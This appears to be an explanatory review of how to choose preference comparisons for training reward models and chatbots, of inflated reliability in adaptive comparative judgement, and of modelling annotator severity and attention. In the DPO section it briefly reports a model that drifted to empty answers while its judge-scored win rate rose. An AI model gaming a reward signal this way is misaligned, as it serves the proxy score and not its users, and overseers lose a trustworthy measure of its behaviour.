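The prompts came from two datasets that Anthropic built to train chatbots to be helpful and harmless. Three open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters supplied the representations. The researchers tested each reward model on 2,000 new prompts with 500 responses each, measuring how well it ranked each prompt's responses and how good its top choice was.

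The two D-optimal rules performed best on both measures, and their results varied less between runs. Both rules did even better with small batches and frequent retraining, while the other rules showed no clear trend with batch size. Retraining the small network takes only minutes, but human annotators would have to wait between rounds or work in shifts.

However, a stronger reward model, rather than human annotators, supplied the labels and scored the final results. It gives a response the same score every time and computes that score from features of the text, much like the model trained on its labels. Human annotators get tired, disagree with each other, and may notice things that the features leave out. The trial therefore shows that D-optimal selection works when the assumptions behind it are roughly true.

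This caveat matters most for the finding that every rule did better when the program could compare responses to different prompts. The entropy rule improved the most. Such comparisons are useful in principle because comparisons within prompts leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. A reward model can make them easily because it scores every response on one scale, but it is less clear how a person should decide whether a poem about a goldfish is better than a piece of tax advice. Shen and colleagues note that the method assumes a single reward function underlies all such judgments.

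### Settling which response is better

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, argue that a reward model should identify the better response in every pair, which requires only the sign of each score gap, not precise weights. If we know only that a gap is between 1 and 5, the uncertainty is large but harmless, because the first response is better anywhere in that range. If the gap is between −0.2 and 0.3, the uncertainty is much smaller, but either response could be better. D-optimality doesn't depend on whether an interval includes zero, and neither does G-optimality, which minimises the largest prediction variance across all the pairs.

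Their simpler algorithm selects the pair with the most "remaining uncertainty", which is the half-width of the confidence interval minus the size of the estimated gap. A positive value means the interval still includes zero. Here are four invented pairs, with intervals that extend two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Standard error | Chance that the first response wins | D-optimal gain | Remaining uncertainty |
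|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 52% | 0.010 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 62% | 0.081 | **0.7** |
| C | 2.5 | 1.2 | 92% | **0.096** | −0.1 |
| D | 5.0 | 1.5 | 99% | 0.015 | −2.0 |

An entropy rule would select A, and a rule based on the largest gap or the widest interval would select D. D-optimality selects C, even though C's interval runs from 0.1 to 4.9, so the sign is already clear. Zhao and Jun's rule selects B, whose interval runs from −0.7 to 1.7, so the sign is still uncertain.

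The savings can be large. Imagine 100 comparisons so unrelated that a label on one tells us nothing about the rest. The gap is 1 in 99 of them and 0.1 in the last. The number of labels it takes to settle a sign grows with one over the gap squared, so the last comparison needs about 100 times as many labels as each of the others. A rule that looks only at uncertainty keeps labelling all 100 at similar rates until it settles the last one, which takes a number of labels proportional to 100 × 100, or 10,000. Zhao and Jun prove that their rule needs a number proportional to 99 + 100, or about 200, because it drops each comparison once its sign is clear. (Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.)

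Their other algorithm has a more general guarantee. It starts with a G-optimal sample to get a rough estimate, then works in rounds. In each round it calculates which mix of comparisons would best narrow the intervals that still matter, collects the labels, and drops every pair whose estimated gap exceeds a threshold. It then halves the threshold. At the end it collects a fresh label for every comparison selected in those rounds and fits the final model to the fresh labels alone. It does this because the confidence bound is valid only if the selection didn't depend on the labels. This doubles the number of labels from the main rounds.

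Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the number of labels needed by any algorithm with the same guarantee. Leaving out constants and logarithms again, the main term in their algorithm's label count is at most 1.2 times this bound if no true gap is larger than 2. If gaps reach 5, the factor is 19, so the algorithm may need far more labels than the minimum when some comparisons are very lopsided.

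In their main experiment, they tested the simpler algorithm on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, using the original human labels. They kept the language model fixed, trained only a linear last layer, and selected 50 pairs at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, models trained on the algorithm's selections predicted held-out human choices better than models trained on selections from any of the five alternatives.

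D-optimal selection did well early on and then nearly stopped improving, while uncertainty sampling, which selects the pairs with the smallest estimated reward gaps, started slowly and caught up. This makes sense because, when there are few labels, they provide no information about many directions in the feature space, and D-optimal selection covers those directions efficiently. Later, most of the remaining mistakes are on pairs with similar rewards, but D-optimal selection keeps spreading comparisons across all directions.

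Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to the D-optimal rule not using the labels, but their formula for the rule does use them, through the factor p(1 − p). That factor falls only from 0.25 to 0.20 as the predicted gap grows from 0 to 1, so the labels have little effect on which pairs the rule selects unless the gaps are large.

Selecting only close calls can also fail. In a simulation with 100 pairs, Zhao and Jun gave 60 pairs large gaps and 40 pairs small ones, and made the hard pairs differ from each other mostly along a single direction. Uncertainty sampling selected the hard pairs, whose labels gave little information about the other directions. It therefore left many of the easy pairs unsettled and did much worse than every other method, including random selection.

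One objection to their goal is that it treats all mistakes as equally bad. If two responses differ by 0.05, choosing the wrong one does almost no harm, yet settling that pair takes 400 times as many labels as settling a gap of 1. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should give a detailed ranking and not just pick a winner. But when they used the trained models to choose the best of eight responses, their rule had only a small advantage over D-optimality. It did better than every alternative at all three label budgets, but some of the confidence intervals included zero. For training a chatbot, the best rule may be a compromise between the two that gives less weight to pairs where a mistake would matter less.

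### Ranked lists

An annotator can also rank several responses at once. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, the annotator picks a favourite, then a favourite from the rest, and so on. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* starts with a given set of lists and calculates how often to ask about each. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) lets the program choose the lists, which is much harder because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 responses out of 100. Its algorithm searches a random sample of lists at each step and gradually builds a D-optimal mix.

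It beat random lists both with simulated rankings and with existing relevance rankings from two search datasets. Longer lists also gave better results for the same number of questions, unsurprisingly, since a ranking of ten answers settles 45 pairs. But ranking ten answers takes an annotator far longer than making a single comparison. To find the best list length, we would need to compare results for the same amount of annotator time.

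### Random selection as the baseline

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model. In the online version, the chatbot generates new responses throughout training, a judge labels some pairs of them, and the chatbot learns from those labels. The experiments used four open models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The judges were three reward models of varying strength and three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.

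Their selection rule has two steps and follows one that William Muldrew and colleagues proposed in 2024. It first picks the prompts for which the chatbot's responses have the highest entropy. From those, it takes the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, which for a response y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = β ln(probability of y now / probability of y before DPO)

where β is a constant that controls how far the chatbot can move from its starting point. (A further term depends only on the prompt and cancels out when we compare two responses.) The implicit reward is high for responses that training has made more likely.

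Oh's team then asked the judge to compare each trained chatbot with its own starting point, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. They also measured the change in average accuracy on standard benchmarks, to check whether the chatbot had lost other abilities. The table shows some of their results, each averaged over three runs.

| Task, chatbot and judge | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, active selection | Change in accuracy, random pairs (points) | Change in accuracy, active selection (points) |
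|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Following instructions, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Following instructions, Gemma-2B, Skywork | 53.0% | 56.0% | −9.6 | −9.4 |

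Active selection did not reliably improve win rate. Random pairs did better on average than actively selected pairs in all six settings that Oh and colleagues report with a GPT-5 judge. On the instruction-following task, active selection with these judges ended with win rates between 49% and 52%, so it barely improved the chatbot.

They did find that active selection helped in settings where training tended to collapse. In one collapse, with a judge that scores safety, Gemma-2B learned to give shorter and shorter answers until all 16 of its sampled responses were empty. Its win rate was above 70% by then. On the harmlessness task, active selection avoided such collapses for Gemma-2B with the Beaver and DeBERTa judges, while random selection lost 10 to 12 points of accuracy on average.

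This is weak evidence of a stabilising effect. For Gemma-2B with Beaver, the average change of −9.6 has a standard deviation of 15.9, which is about what we'd see if one run out of three lost 28 points and the other two lost none. Active selection also lost 9 points in the last two rows of the table, and in one of those settings random selection was stable.

Active selection also lengthened each cycle of selecting pairs and training on them from 9 seconds to 181, because the program has to generate and score many more candidates. The extra time isn't worthwhile if an AI judge supplies the labels, but it might be with human annotators. If a GPU costs $4 an hour to rent, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents, which could easily be less than the price of one careful human judgment.

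### Why the results differ

Oh and colleagues didn't test D-optimality. Shen's trial compared eight rules, and one of them, maximum difference, did worse than the D-optimal rules. Maximum difference is much like the second step of Oh's rule, so this result also counts against Oh's rule.

We can see why from the training loss. When the judge agrees with the implicit reward, the size of a DPO update is proportional to σ(−gap), the probability the model gave to the other outcome. That probability is 50% for a gap of 0, 12% for a gap of 2 and 0.7% for a gap of 5. Selecting the pairs with the largest gaps therefore teaches the chatbot almost nothing, unless the implicit reward is wrong. The first step has a different problem. It measures how varied the chatbot's responses are, and a request for a poem has many possible responses even if the chatbot has learned exactly which poems people like.

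Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, ran into the same problem. They also tested the rule from Muldrew and colleagues, which did well with one model but did worse than random selection with Llama 2. They suggest that the rule works at first because the implicit reward is inaccurate, so many of the large gaps are mistakes that a label can correct. As the estimates improve, more of the large gaps come from pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

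Their own rule is closer to D-optimality. It computes the gradient of each response's implicit reward, which is how the reward would change with small changes to the model's parameters, and selects pairs whose gradients differ in ways that earlier selections haven't covered. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of features, so the rule extends the last-layer method to the whole network, though without the factor p(1 − p). To keep the computation manageable, they compute gradients only for a small set of added parameters and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection. They scale all gradients to the same length, because longer responses tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise select too few long responses. After each selection they update the record of what is covered, which prevents the duplicates that Shen's shortcut allows.

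Lin and colleagues selected 50 pairs at a time from 3,000 and trained chatbots to summarise posts and answer questions. Their selection rule produced higher average rewards than random selection for all three models they tried. So active selection can help even when the goal is a better chatbot rather than a more accurate reward model, which means the difference in goals can't fully explain the negative result. However, the same reward model supplied the labels and scored the chatbots. The empty responses in Oh's experiments show that a score from the judge used in training can go up while the chatbot gets worse.

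Which data to collect still depends on the goal. In another experiment, Lin's team started from two versions of one model, fine-tuned on different data, and trained both on each of three sets of comparisons. The set that was best for one version was the worst for the other. The methods from Shen and from Zhao and Jun choose pairs to improve a reward model, regardless of which chatbot will later learn from it. Zhao and Jun say it is still an open question how a reward model's accuracy affects the finished chatbot.

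Oh and colleagues attribute this result to the pool of candidate responses. They suggest that modern chatbots already know so much that any pair of their fresh responses is useful for training, which leaves little for active selection to add. This may be part of the explanation. But if all pairs were equally useful, active selection would have tied with random selection, and it lost with the GPT-5 judges. Lin's team also generated new responses in every round and still found a benefit from active selection. I think the selection rule is the more likely explanation, though none of these studies tried D-optimality or ActiveDPO in Oh's set-up, with the same judges and benchmark checks.

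Even a good rule for choosing comparisons may help less with the largest chatbots. Lin and colleagues note that selection methods tend to give more similar results as models get larger, and when the labels are very noisy. The chatbots in these experiments had at most about 8 billion parameters, and the leading ones are much larger.

### Evidence from human labels

Shen's, Oh's and Lin's teams got their labels from AI models. Thekumparampil's team used human judgments from existing datasets, as did Zhao and Jun. None of the five teams had people judge comparisons after an algorithm chose them. Recorded labels are good for testing whether an algorithm can find the most useful pairs in a collection. But the algorithm can only choose pairs that someone has already compared, and it can't get a second judgment on a close call.

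The Bradley–Terry model allows for more disagreement when two responses are close, but it assumes that annotators pay the same attention to every pair. Someone who gets one difficult comparison after another may slow down or start clicking at random. If that halved an annotator's competence β, evenly matched pairs would provide only a quarter as much information, which would cancel the advantage of a rule that selects pairs four times as informative as random ones.

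## Why adaptive comparison can overstate its own reliability

British teachers and examiners have for years judged pairs that an algorithm has just chosen, a step the reward-model experiments left out. In comparative judgement, teachers decide which of two pieces of student work is better, and a program fits the Bradley–Terry model to their choices. In adaptive comparative judgement, the program also chooses the pairs, matching pieces with similar estimated scores. A developer might rank AI responses in much the same way.

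*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes the first large trial, in which 28 judges compared 357 design portfolios. For the first four rounds, the program paired portfolios that had won equally often, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that, it looked for pairs about 0.67 apart on the estimated scale. At that distance, the better portfolio should win two times out of three, and the comparison gives 90% of the maximum information. The judges made 3,416 comparisons, fewer than 6% of the possible pairs, and the program reported a reliability of 0.95. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays. Conventional marking is often less reliable, and the method attracted a lot of interest.

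### Scale separation reliability

The figure in these reports is the scale separation reliability (SSR), the estimated share of the variance in the scores that comes from true differences in quality:

SSR = (S² − MSE) / S²

Here S² is the variance of the estimated scores and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. Subtracting MSE is meant to remove the variance due to noise, so the numerator estimates the variance of the true scores. In the portfolio trial, the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical standard error of 0.67, so the SSR was 1 − 0.67²/3², or 0.95.

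This resembles the reliability formula for adaptive tests, 1 − SE², where the trait has a standard deviation of 1 by definition. In comparative judgement, however, the spread of the scores is estimated from the same judgements as the scores. Anything that widens this spread therefore raises the SSR, unless the standard errors grow to match. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) contrasts the SSR with the squared correlation between estimated and true scores, which is the reliability we care about. Researchers can compute that correlation only in simulations, because nobody knows the true scores of real essays.

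### Random data and real essays

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, ran such simulations and found that adaptive pairing could substantially inflate the SSR. They obtained values above 0.8 even from random data.

Alastair Pollitt, who had developed the method, objected that the simulations didn't represent real assessments. Bramley and Sylvia Vitello therefore tested the method on 150 English essays from the GCSE, the exam that pupils in England take at 16. In one study, 18 examiners judged pairs that an adaptive program chose. In another, 16 different examiners judged random pairs of the same essays. The first group also judged every possible pair from a subset of 20 essays, which let Bramley and Vitello measure how far the adaptive program had stretched the scale.

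The adaptive study reported a reliability of 0.97. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) gives 0.82 for the all-against-all comparisons and 0.70 for the study with random pairs, or 0.84 and 0.72 in its final analysis. So adaptive pairing may have improved reliability somewhat, but by much less than the program reported. The scores from random pairs also correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for another by the same pupil.

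The spread of the scores explains most of the difference. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) lists the standard deviations as 4.65 for the adaptive study, 1.77 for the random one and 1.52 for all the data together. Working backwards through the formula gives a mean squared error of about 0.65 for the adaptive study and 0.94 for the random one. The SSR would have been 0.79 with the adaptive study's smaller errors and the random study's spread, and 0.96 with the random study's larger errors and the adaptive study's spread.

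The number of judgements can't explain this, since each essay had about 14 in the adaptive study and 13 in the random one. Combining all the studies gave 31 judgements per essay, but the reported reliability was lower than for the adaptive study alone.

### How early luck becomes permanent

At the start, the program has no data on the essays and pairs them at random or by crude counts of wins. Some mediocre essays win their first comparisons because they meet weak opponents or a judge makes an odd choice. The program then uses these lucky results to choose the next pairs. De Vrindt, Van den Noortgate and Debeer (2022), in *Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments*, point out that it can take many further comparisons to correct such an essay's inflated score.

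Suppose four essays, A to D, are equally good, so every judgement is a coin toss. The first few results put them in the order A, B, C, D by chance. The program then compares neighbours, because they seem closest in quality, and the higher essay in each pair wins three of four judgements. This is unlucky but not outlandish, since four coin tosses split three to one half the time. The best-fitting gap between neighbours is ln 3, or 1.1. The gaps add up, so A scores 3.3 above D.

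No judge has compared A with D. The program estimates that A would win 96% of the time, so it calculates that the comparison would yield only 0.03 units of information, against 0.19 for a pair of neighbours. The D-optimal rule gives the comparison more weight because the gap between A and D is so uncertain, but it still favours neighbours, with a gain of 0.22 against 0.13 for A and D. In reality, A and D are equally likely to win, and comparing them would yield 0.25 units. Because the program overestimates the gap between them, it avoids the comparison that would correct the error.

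Suppose someone compares A with D four times anyway, and each wins twice. Refitting the model cuts the gap between their scores from 3.3 to 0.8. Before these four judgements, the SSR was 0.45, even though the true reliability was zero. Now the SSR is below zero, because the scores vary less than we would expect from noise alone, given their standard errors.

Hamilton and Tawn show that the Bradley–Terry model gives the same estimates from a given set of results whether the pairs were chosen randomly or adaptively. But adaptive pairing makes extreme sets of results more common. When two strong essays are compared, one has to win, and beating a strong opponent raises its score a lot. This would even out with enough comparisons between the two, but most assessments end long before that.

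Hamilton and Tawn compare this to the effect of a stopping rule. If someone tosses a fair coin until the first head and then reports the share of tosses that were heads, the reported share averages 69% over many repetitions. It would average 50% if the number of tosses were fixed in advance.

In comparative judgement, assessors often stop when the scale separation reliability (SSR) reaches a target, and De Vrindt and colleagues warn that an inflated SSR can make them stop too early. They cite simulations by Bramley in which a true reliability of 0.70 could appear as 0.95.

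### Adaptive tests also select their own errors

Ordinary adaptive tests have a related problem. They tend to pick items whose discrimination has been overestimated, which psychometricians call capitalisation on chance. Van der Linden and Glas, in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, treat this as a general hazard of choosing the best few from many candidates.

Their earlier study, from 2000, found that adaptive programs more often used items that had been calibrated on fewer people. Those items had larger errors, so more of them looked exceptionally good. The Sympson–Hetter method of limiting exposure solved only part of the problem.

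Olea, Barrada and colleagues measured this effect in *Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2012) by simulating adaptive and random tests from the same item banks. With 788 items calibrated on 500 people, more than 90% of the items given to some people of middling ability in the adaptive test had overestimated discrimination. Across a wide range of abilities, the adaptive test overstated its information by about 30%, and by almost 40% in the worst case. A 30% overstatement makes the reported standard error about 12% too small. Random tests had very little of this bias. Calibrating on 1,000 people reduced the overstatement to 12–24%, but a larger bank increased it because the adaptive test had more items with overestimated discrimination to choose from.

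The ability estimates in these adaptive tests were still nearly unbiased and more accurate than those from random tests; only their stated precision was wrong. The problem is worse in comparative judgement because it has no separate calibration. The same judgements determine which essays are compared, how far apart their scores are, and how reliable those scores appear.

Van der Linden and Glas's remedy for tests is cross-validation, which checks the results against estimates that weren't used to choose the items. Zhao and Jun did something similar in the algorithm that collects fresh labels before fitting the final reward model. Olea and colleagues made the early choices partly random, which reduced the overstatement without making the ability estimates less accurate. Ignoring discrimination altogether nearly eliminated the overstatement but made the ability estimates worse.

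### Pairing less closely

The developers of the portfolio software accepted the problem. Carolina Rangel-Smith and Declan Lynch simulated 100 pieces of work over 40 rounds of judging, with different levels of adaptivity. Kimbell reports that the SSR was biased in the first ten rounds at every setting, and that adaptivity added most to the bias when judges were inconsistent. Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended either a gap of at least 1.5 units between paired pieces with at least 15 rounds of judging, or a gap of at least 2.5 units with at least 12 rounds. Bramley told Kimbell in 2020 that the 1.5-unit gap and the 15 rounds seemed sensible, but asked whether adaptivity was worth using at all.

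Adaptive pairing could at most roughly halve the number of judgements if true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley considers realistic for student work. With that spread, random pairs provide 0.125 units of information on average, and perfectly matched pairs provide 0.25. The original gap of 0.67 gives 0.22, a gap of 1.5 gives 0.15, and a gap of 2.5 gives only 0.07, which is less than random pairs provide. These figures slightly understate the information from wider gaps, because estimated gaps tend to be larger than the true ones. Still, the safer versions of the method, which use wider gaps, seem to give up most of its advantage.

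Adaptivity helps more when quality varies widely and judges agree about it. Rangel-Smith and Lynch also simulated a standard deviation of 6.6 in quality, where random pairs would average only 0.04 units of information and perfect matching could save about five judgements in six. I expect adaptivity to help much less with responses from a single chatbot, since many pairs are already similar in quality.

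Another approach is to choose better early pairs instead of more random ones. De Vrindt and colleagues used the similarity of the texts to choose the first pairs, then gradually gave more weight to Fisher information as judgements came in. In their simulations, this reduced both the inflation in reliability and the number of judgements needed. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2020) designed a selection algorithm that accounts for the uncertainty of the scores, and it produced smaller standard errors than random pairing.

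More comparisons would help under any design. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* tentatively recommends 41 comparisons per item, based on simulations with random pairs. The GCSE studies had about a third as many, and a response in a reward-model dataset is typically compared only once.

### Correcting the scores

Another approach keeps the adaptive pairs and corrects the estimates. Most software already adds a penalty that pulls extreme scores inwards, partly because an essay that won every comparison would otherwise get an infinite score. Hamilton and Tawn tested several penalties on the GCSE data. The table shows the standard deviation of the scores under three approaches. A good method should give similar standard deviations for the adaptive study and for all the data combined.

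| Estimation method | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.60 | – | 1.52 |
| ε-adjustment, ε = 0.3 | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| α-adjustment, α = 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α-adjustment, α = 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The ε-adjustment, the usual choice in comparative judgement, pulls an essay's score towards the centre of the scale according to the share of comparisons the essay has won. Under adaptive pairing, strong and weak essays alike win about half their comparisons, so the adjustment has little effect. The α-adjustment treats every essay as if it had also won and lost a tiny fraction of a comparison against each of the others. This makes up, to a small degree, for the comparisons that adaptive pairing leaves out, including those between the top and bottom of the scale. But the right size of α depends on how adaptive the pairing was.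 A value of 0.5 worked well for adaptively paired essays but shrank the scores of randomly paired ones too much.

Hamilton and Tawn prefer to estimate the bias with a bootstrap, which repeats the whole assessment in simulation. The analyst treats the fitted scores as true, simulates new judgements, and uses the same program to choose the pairs. Suppose an essay with a fitted score of 4 averages 5 in these simulations. The process has added 1, so the analyst subtracts 1 from the original score to get 3. In simulated Swiss tournaments with 100 items and 20 rounds, this correction brought the bias close to zero for three different distributions of quality. However, it requires the exact pairing rules, so Hamilton and Tawn couldn't try it on the GCSE essays, because the details of that pairing algorithm weren't available. The simulated judges also follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so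 the bootstrap can't correct for the ways real judges depart from that model.

The newest work, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026), starts from a prior for the scores and calculates reliability from the posterior. It divides the average posterior variance by the variance of the posterior means and subtracts the result from one. If the model and the prior are right, Bayes' rule gives the correct posterior however the program chose the pairs. The new measure then underestimates reliability, and a true reliability of 0.70 would appear as about 0.57.

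In the team's simulations, the reliability measure rose as the rankings became more accurate. That is encouraging, but the measure could still be too high, and the simulated judges did not differ in their standards. One of the team's selection rules also picks the pair expected to raise the reliability measure most. When that rule is used, I would want other evidence that the scores are reliable.

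Jayasinghe and colleagues also prove that the estimates converge on the true scores under adaptive selection, as long as every pair keeps receiving some minimum share of the comparisons. Choosing a small fraction of pairs at random meets this condition. In the four-essay example, A would then eventually be compared with D. But the proof covers only the long run, so it doesn't show that the reported reliability is right after 15 judgements per essay.

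### Two teams and a random holdout

Researchers can detect the problem without relying on any of these corrections. Bramley suggested having two teams of judges assess the same work in separate sessions and correlating the results. If the SSR is right and both teams look for the same qualities, the correlation should be about as high as the SSR. Kimbell describes two mathematics studies where this was roughly true, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 and an SSR around 0.9. But when two teams judged essays for the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification, the SSR was 0.95 and the correlation only 0.64.

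Some of that gap may be real disagreement about what makes a good essay. The SSR can miss this too, because the model gives each essay a single score for all judges. Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, name two widely used estimates of reliability: the SSR and split-halves reliability, which correlates the scores from two halves of the judges. According to Jayasinghe and colleagues, meta-analyses of 26 assessments and 101 datasets found that the SSR is generally a good guide to agreement between judges. In adaptive designs, the two halves of the judges should work separately from the first round. Splitting the data afterwards is a weaker check, because chance results in the early rounds can affect the pairings in both halves.

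A random holdout requires fewer judgments than a second full assessment. Before judging starts, the developer reserves perhaps one comparison in ten for pairs drawn at random from all possible pairs. The developer doesn't use the answers to fit the scores or choose later pairs, and at the end checks how well the fitted scores predict them.

The holdout has to be random because adaptively chosen pairs are nearly all close calls, which provide little evidence about the scale. Suppose the scores are stretched to three times their true spread. For a pair with an estimated gap of 0.3 and a true gap of 0.1, the model predicts that the higher-scored essay will win 29 of 50 comparisons. The actual number will be about 26, a difference that could easily be chance. For an estimated gap of 3 and a true gap of 1, the model predicts 48 wins, and the actual number will be about 37.

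The slope from a logistic regression of the held-out answers on the estimated gaps summarises the result. A slope of 1 means the scale is about right, and a slope of one third means it is three times too wide, as the adaptive GCSE scores appear to have been. The same check works for a reward model trained on actively selected comparisons, but the held-out pairs should come from the prompts and responses that the developer wants the model to score, and people should judge them. If another reward model judges them instead, the check only measures agreement with that model.

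## Modelling annotators: severity, consistency and skill

The Bradley–Terry model does not account for who made each judgment. But some annotators are harsher than others, some avoid the ends of a grading scale, and some read more carefully. Psychometricians have long modelled these differences among examiners, and the same models work for annotators.

### Severity in ratings

The model that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use is a version of the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989. In symbols, for one summary, one criterion and one rater,

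ln(P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

where θ is the summary's quality, δ the strictness of the criterion, ρ the rater's severity, and τₖ this rater's own threshold for moving up to grade k from the grade below.

Raising a rater's severity by one unit has the same effect as lowering the summary's quality by one unit. The thresholds capture centrality, a preference for the middle of the scale. Suppose there are three grades, a summary's quality is 2, and δ and ρ are both zero. A rater with thresholds at −1 and 1 gives the summary the top grade 72% of the time. A rater with thresholds at −3 and 3 does so 27% of the time and otherwise nearly always picks the middle grade. The second rater isn't more severe, because they would also give a bad summary the middle grade.

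Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted this model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected from 15 trained raters. The raters rated summaries from 19 sources: 17 versions of language models, human writers, and a program that copies an article's first three sentences.

The raters didn't agree very well. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For the 371 summaries graded by at least two raters, it ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. These figures somewhat understate the raters' agreement, because most grades were near the top of the scale and kappa tends to be low when grades bunch together. On factual accuracy, pairs of raters gave the same grade 68.5% of the time.

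T5, which was trained on human-written summaries, had the highest average raw grade of the language models, and the best model trained with human feedback came third. After the grades were adjusted for raters, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, ahead of T5 and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some sources had looked good only because lenient raters graded them.

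That explanation doesn't fit the design well. Most raters graded all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a severe rater should have lowered every source's average by about the same amount. The fitting method may matter more. The researchers fitted the model to each source separately because they couldn't estimate a version that included the source as another term. Each fit has its own zero point, so quality estimates are comparable across sources only if the zero points are linked, for example by assuming that the raters' average severity was the same for every source. If that assumption is wrong, the ranking can change for reasons unrelated to lenient raters.

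Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's checks mostly supported the model's other assumptions. The four criteria behaved roughly like measures of a single trait, and only one source showed a notable dependence between two criteria. But four criteria are too few for a demanding test, and they call the study a proof of concept. Their findings about individual raters seem more secure than the new ranking. Three raters were consistently lenient across sources, and three others were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale. A manager could use such estimates to decide whom to retrain.

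### What remains when annotators compare

Andrich showed that an annotator's private standard, or severity, drops out of a comparison. Discrimination does not. Suppose an annotator's impression of a response with score s is βs − ρ, where ρ is severity and β is how strongly the impression follows the score. Then

impression of A − impression of B = (βs(A) − ρ) − (βs(B) − ρ) = β(s(A) − s(B))

If the chance of choosing A depends on the difference between the impressions through the logistic function,

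P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(s(A) − s(B)))

This is the model with annotator competence from the first section, where β is the annotator's discrimination. In pairwise data, β is the main annotator parameter left to estimate, because comparisons have no grades and therefore no thresholds.

A rater's severity cancels out of a pairwise comparison only if it applies equally to both responses. In the summarization study, estimates of a rater's severity varied from source to source.

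### Checking annotators against known answers

The most direct way to estimate β is to mix in golden questions, which are comparisons with known answers. Suppose an annotator answers 20 golden questions, each with a score gap of 2, and gets 15 right. The most likely β makes the expected success rate 75%, so σ(2β) = 0.75 and β = 0.55. Each answer provides d²p(1 − p) units of information about β, where d is the score gap and p is the chance of a correct answer. The 20 answers provide 15 units in total, so the standard error is 1/√15 = 0.26. This annotator could plausibly be anything from almost random to fully reliable (β = 1). With 100 golden questions, the standard error would be 0.12.

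Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that golden questions should have near-certain answers and look like ordinary questions. To find candidates, they take the comparisons on which a reward model is most confident, and they suggest that human experts then filter the list. On most of their six datasets, the reward model matched the human label for more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons on which it was most confident.

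The researchers tested the idea with 90 annotators on Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants. Some golden questions were disguised as ordinary comparisons, while others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The researchers then compared how accurately annotators who passed every check and those who failed at least one answered the ordinary questions. The difference was larger with the disguised questions. This is evidence that disguised questions are better at identifying careful annotators, but not that checks or bonuses make people more careful.

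Golden questions can be too easy. As in the earlier caution example, they give the most information when βd is about 2.4, where the annotator is right 92% of the time. If the gap is much larger, even someone with a low β almost always answers correctly, so the question identifies only people who aren't reading at all.

Inattention needs a different model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*How Humans Help LLMs*, 2025) assume that an annotator pays attention to a comparison with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. If an attentive annotator picks A with probability p, the overall probability of picking A is ηp + (1 − η)/2. Under this model, an annotator with η = 0.8 gets 10% of even the most obvious comparisons wrong, so the easiest golden questions are the best for detecting inattention.

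Companies also have experts check a sample of an annotator's labels. This works badly when comparisons are close. If 60% of attentive annotators would pick A, and the expert also picks A with probability 60%, a fully attentive annotator agrees with the expert 52% of the time, compared with 50% for someone tossing a coin. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that for three of four preference datasets, even an ideal test would need between 100 and 500 checks per annotator.

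One proposed alternative is to show the annotator some comparisons twice. If an attentive annotator gives the same answer 95% of the time, one who pays attention to 80% of comparisons will do so 86% of the time. With 100 repeats, a well-placed cut-off would misjudge either annotator only about 6% of the time. However, someone who always picks the longer response would pass easily. So would someone who always picks the first response, unless the developer swaps the order the second time. The method also assumes that attentive people give stable answers to close comparisons, an assumption discussed in a later section.

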